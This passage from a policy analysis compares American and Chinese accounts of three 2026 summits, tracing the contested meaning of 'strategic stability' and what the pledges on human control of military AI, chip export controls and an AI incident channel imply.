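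The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released on May 17, repeated Xi's phrase but added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". Most of the rest concerned trade, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm products. It did not mention Taiwan, AI or the size of either country's arsenal. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, concludes that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. The White House called two new boards, for trade and investment, the cornerstone of the agreement. Liu notes that the trade board covers only "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude AI and advanced chips.

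The American addition annoyed some Chinese commentators. Wang Peng and Long Yushuai argued in Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026) that Americans use "fairness" to accuse China of subsidising its industries and "reciprocity" to justify matching tariffs. They feared that Washington would turn a framework for coexistence into a list of Chinese concessions and treat Taiwan as a separate matter. They wrote that accepting the Chinese meaning would require the United States to stop suppressing China's development, limit the "securitization of competition", and show restraint on Taiwan, technology and alliances. They acknowledged that all this ran counter to current American policy.

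When Xi visited Washington in September, Beijing kept the American words and added "respect". The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), gives the basis of the relationship as "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". "Respect" probably reintroduces Taiwan without naming it, since Wang Yi had asked for respect for China's core interests. The title of the corresponding American document, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 26, includes "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China".

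| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity"; no mention of Taiwan | Xi's four-part definition; Taiwan the most important issue |
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | An "AI Dialogue"; "respect" added to the formula |
| November, Shenzhen | A pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions | An action plan for strategic stability; AI always under human control |

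The two governments' different names for the September dialogue may cause confusion later. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan reported, but the Chinese list uses "AI". If negotiators ever discussed limiting superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability, an American text could appear to limit all AI.

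According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen in November that the two leaders had given the relationship "new meaning", and both sides agreed to draw up an action plan. Xinhua's Russian service reported that he also repeated his warning about Taiwan. The term "strategic stability" has lasted through three summits partly because neither government has had to accept the other's explanation of it.

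Many Chinese experts value the phrase anyway. Rust quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who said the United States had never before agreed to a Chinese concept for the relationship. Yu (2026), in *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can 'constructive strategic stability' last?*, reports that some Chinese observers took the phrase as a sign that Washington had begun to treat Beijing as an equal. Yu also thinks the calm is useful to China, which wants time to become self-reliant in technology. An American who wants the United States to keep its lead in AI might accept the phrase but object to China using the time this way.

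### Who promised human control

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced the first pledge on military AI. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. Chatham House considered the statement helpful because it eased fears that major nuclear powers might automate the decision and showed that they could agree on something in this field.

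On November 20, 2026, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent made the broader pledge public by telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on it. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

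The first rule would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, but under the third, a general could order an attack and leave every choice of target to machines. An armed force could follow the third rule without changing much, because generals already order major operations. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because an officer who approves an AI's recommendation without reading it is still involved.

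According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate more, prevent risks from AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His statement covers civilian as well as military AI, and he presented it as something the two countries should do, not as a promise they had already made. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. More than a week after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

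A claim by one side can still become a shared position. In May the White House said that the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reported that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. By September the Chinese list of results included a sentence that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but it did not mention North Korea's weapons. A similar sentence on military AI in the action plan would give Bessent's account much more support.

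### What each meaning implies for AI

Under the narrow definition of strategic stability, negotiators would ask only whether an AI system could threaten the other side's ability to retaliate or cause a nuclear launch by mistake. Li reports that Chinese scholars worry about AI in nuclear forces for the same reasons Americans do, and he sees no major obstacle to a consensus that only humans should decide on nuclear use. He also says the two countries have had constructive talks about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, since an accidental launch would threaten both.

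Almost any American policy on AI could affect stability in the broad sense. The table shows how the two meanings would probably apply to five cases.

| Case | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could launch nuclear weapons | Destabilizing | Destabilizing |
| AI that finds missile submarines | Destabilizing | Destabilizing |
| Limits on selling AI chips to China | Mostly irrelevant | A possible breach |
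| Selling autonomous drones to Taiwan | Relevant if a war there could turn nuclear | A serious breach |
| American chatbots that criticise the Communist Party | Irrelevant | A possible threat to political security |

Hong expected export controls and technology restrictions to show whether the two governments meant the same thing by stability. Beijing had already indicated what it wanted during the September summit, when Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) urged the two countries to combine their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". Chip controls guard against China, and Washington tightened them in November, in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new controls to test the truce.

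Three days after the Commerce Department imposed the curbs, Xi told Trump that relations had generally kept a "stable and positive trajectory", so he did not treat the curbs as ending the cooperation. China's broad meaning of strategic stability seems to let Beijing raise a complaint when it chooses, which makes it hard for American officials to know what would end the cooperation.

The narrow meaning would help Washington by mostly removing chip controls from the discussion, but it would make missile defence and the tracking of Chinese submarines central, and the United States wants to keep both. The broad meaning can also serve American purposes. If stability rests on "fairness", American officials could argue that Chinese companies breach it when they train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

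The broad meaning of strategic stability is most dangerous for the AI incident channel that the governments agreed on in September. An AI error would be easiest to mistake for an attack during a quarrel over Taiwan, and China has stopped talks during such quarrels before. The action plan could help by listing the arrangements that both sides would keep open during such a quarrel. China would probably want something in return, such as American restraint on arms sales, because Beijing sees suspending talks as one of its few ways to protest.

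Perkovich thinks the idea of strategic stability can help even if the two governments' leaders don't share a definition and only understand accurately how their views differ. Chatham House suggests finding out how they differ by having one government share its assessment of the risks of a particular AI system and the other comment on it or correct it. An American assessment might describe how an AI adviser could misread a Chinese missile exercise. If a Chinese assessment were about chip licences, Washington would at least learn that Beijing saw them as a danger to stability and not just a trade dispute.
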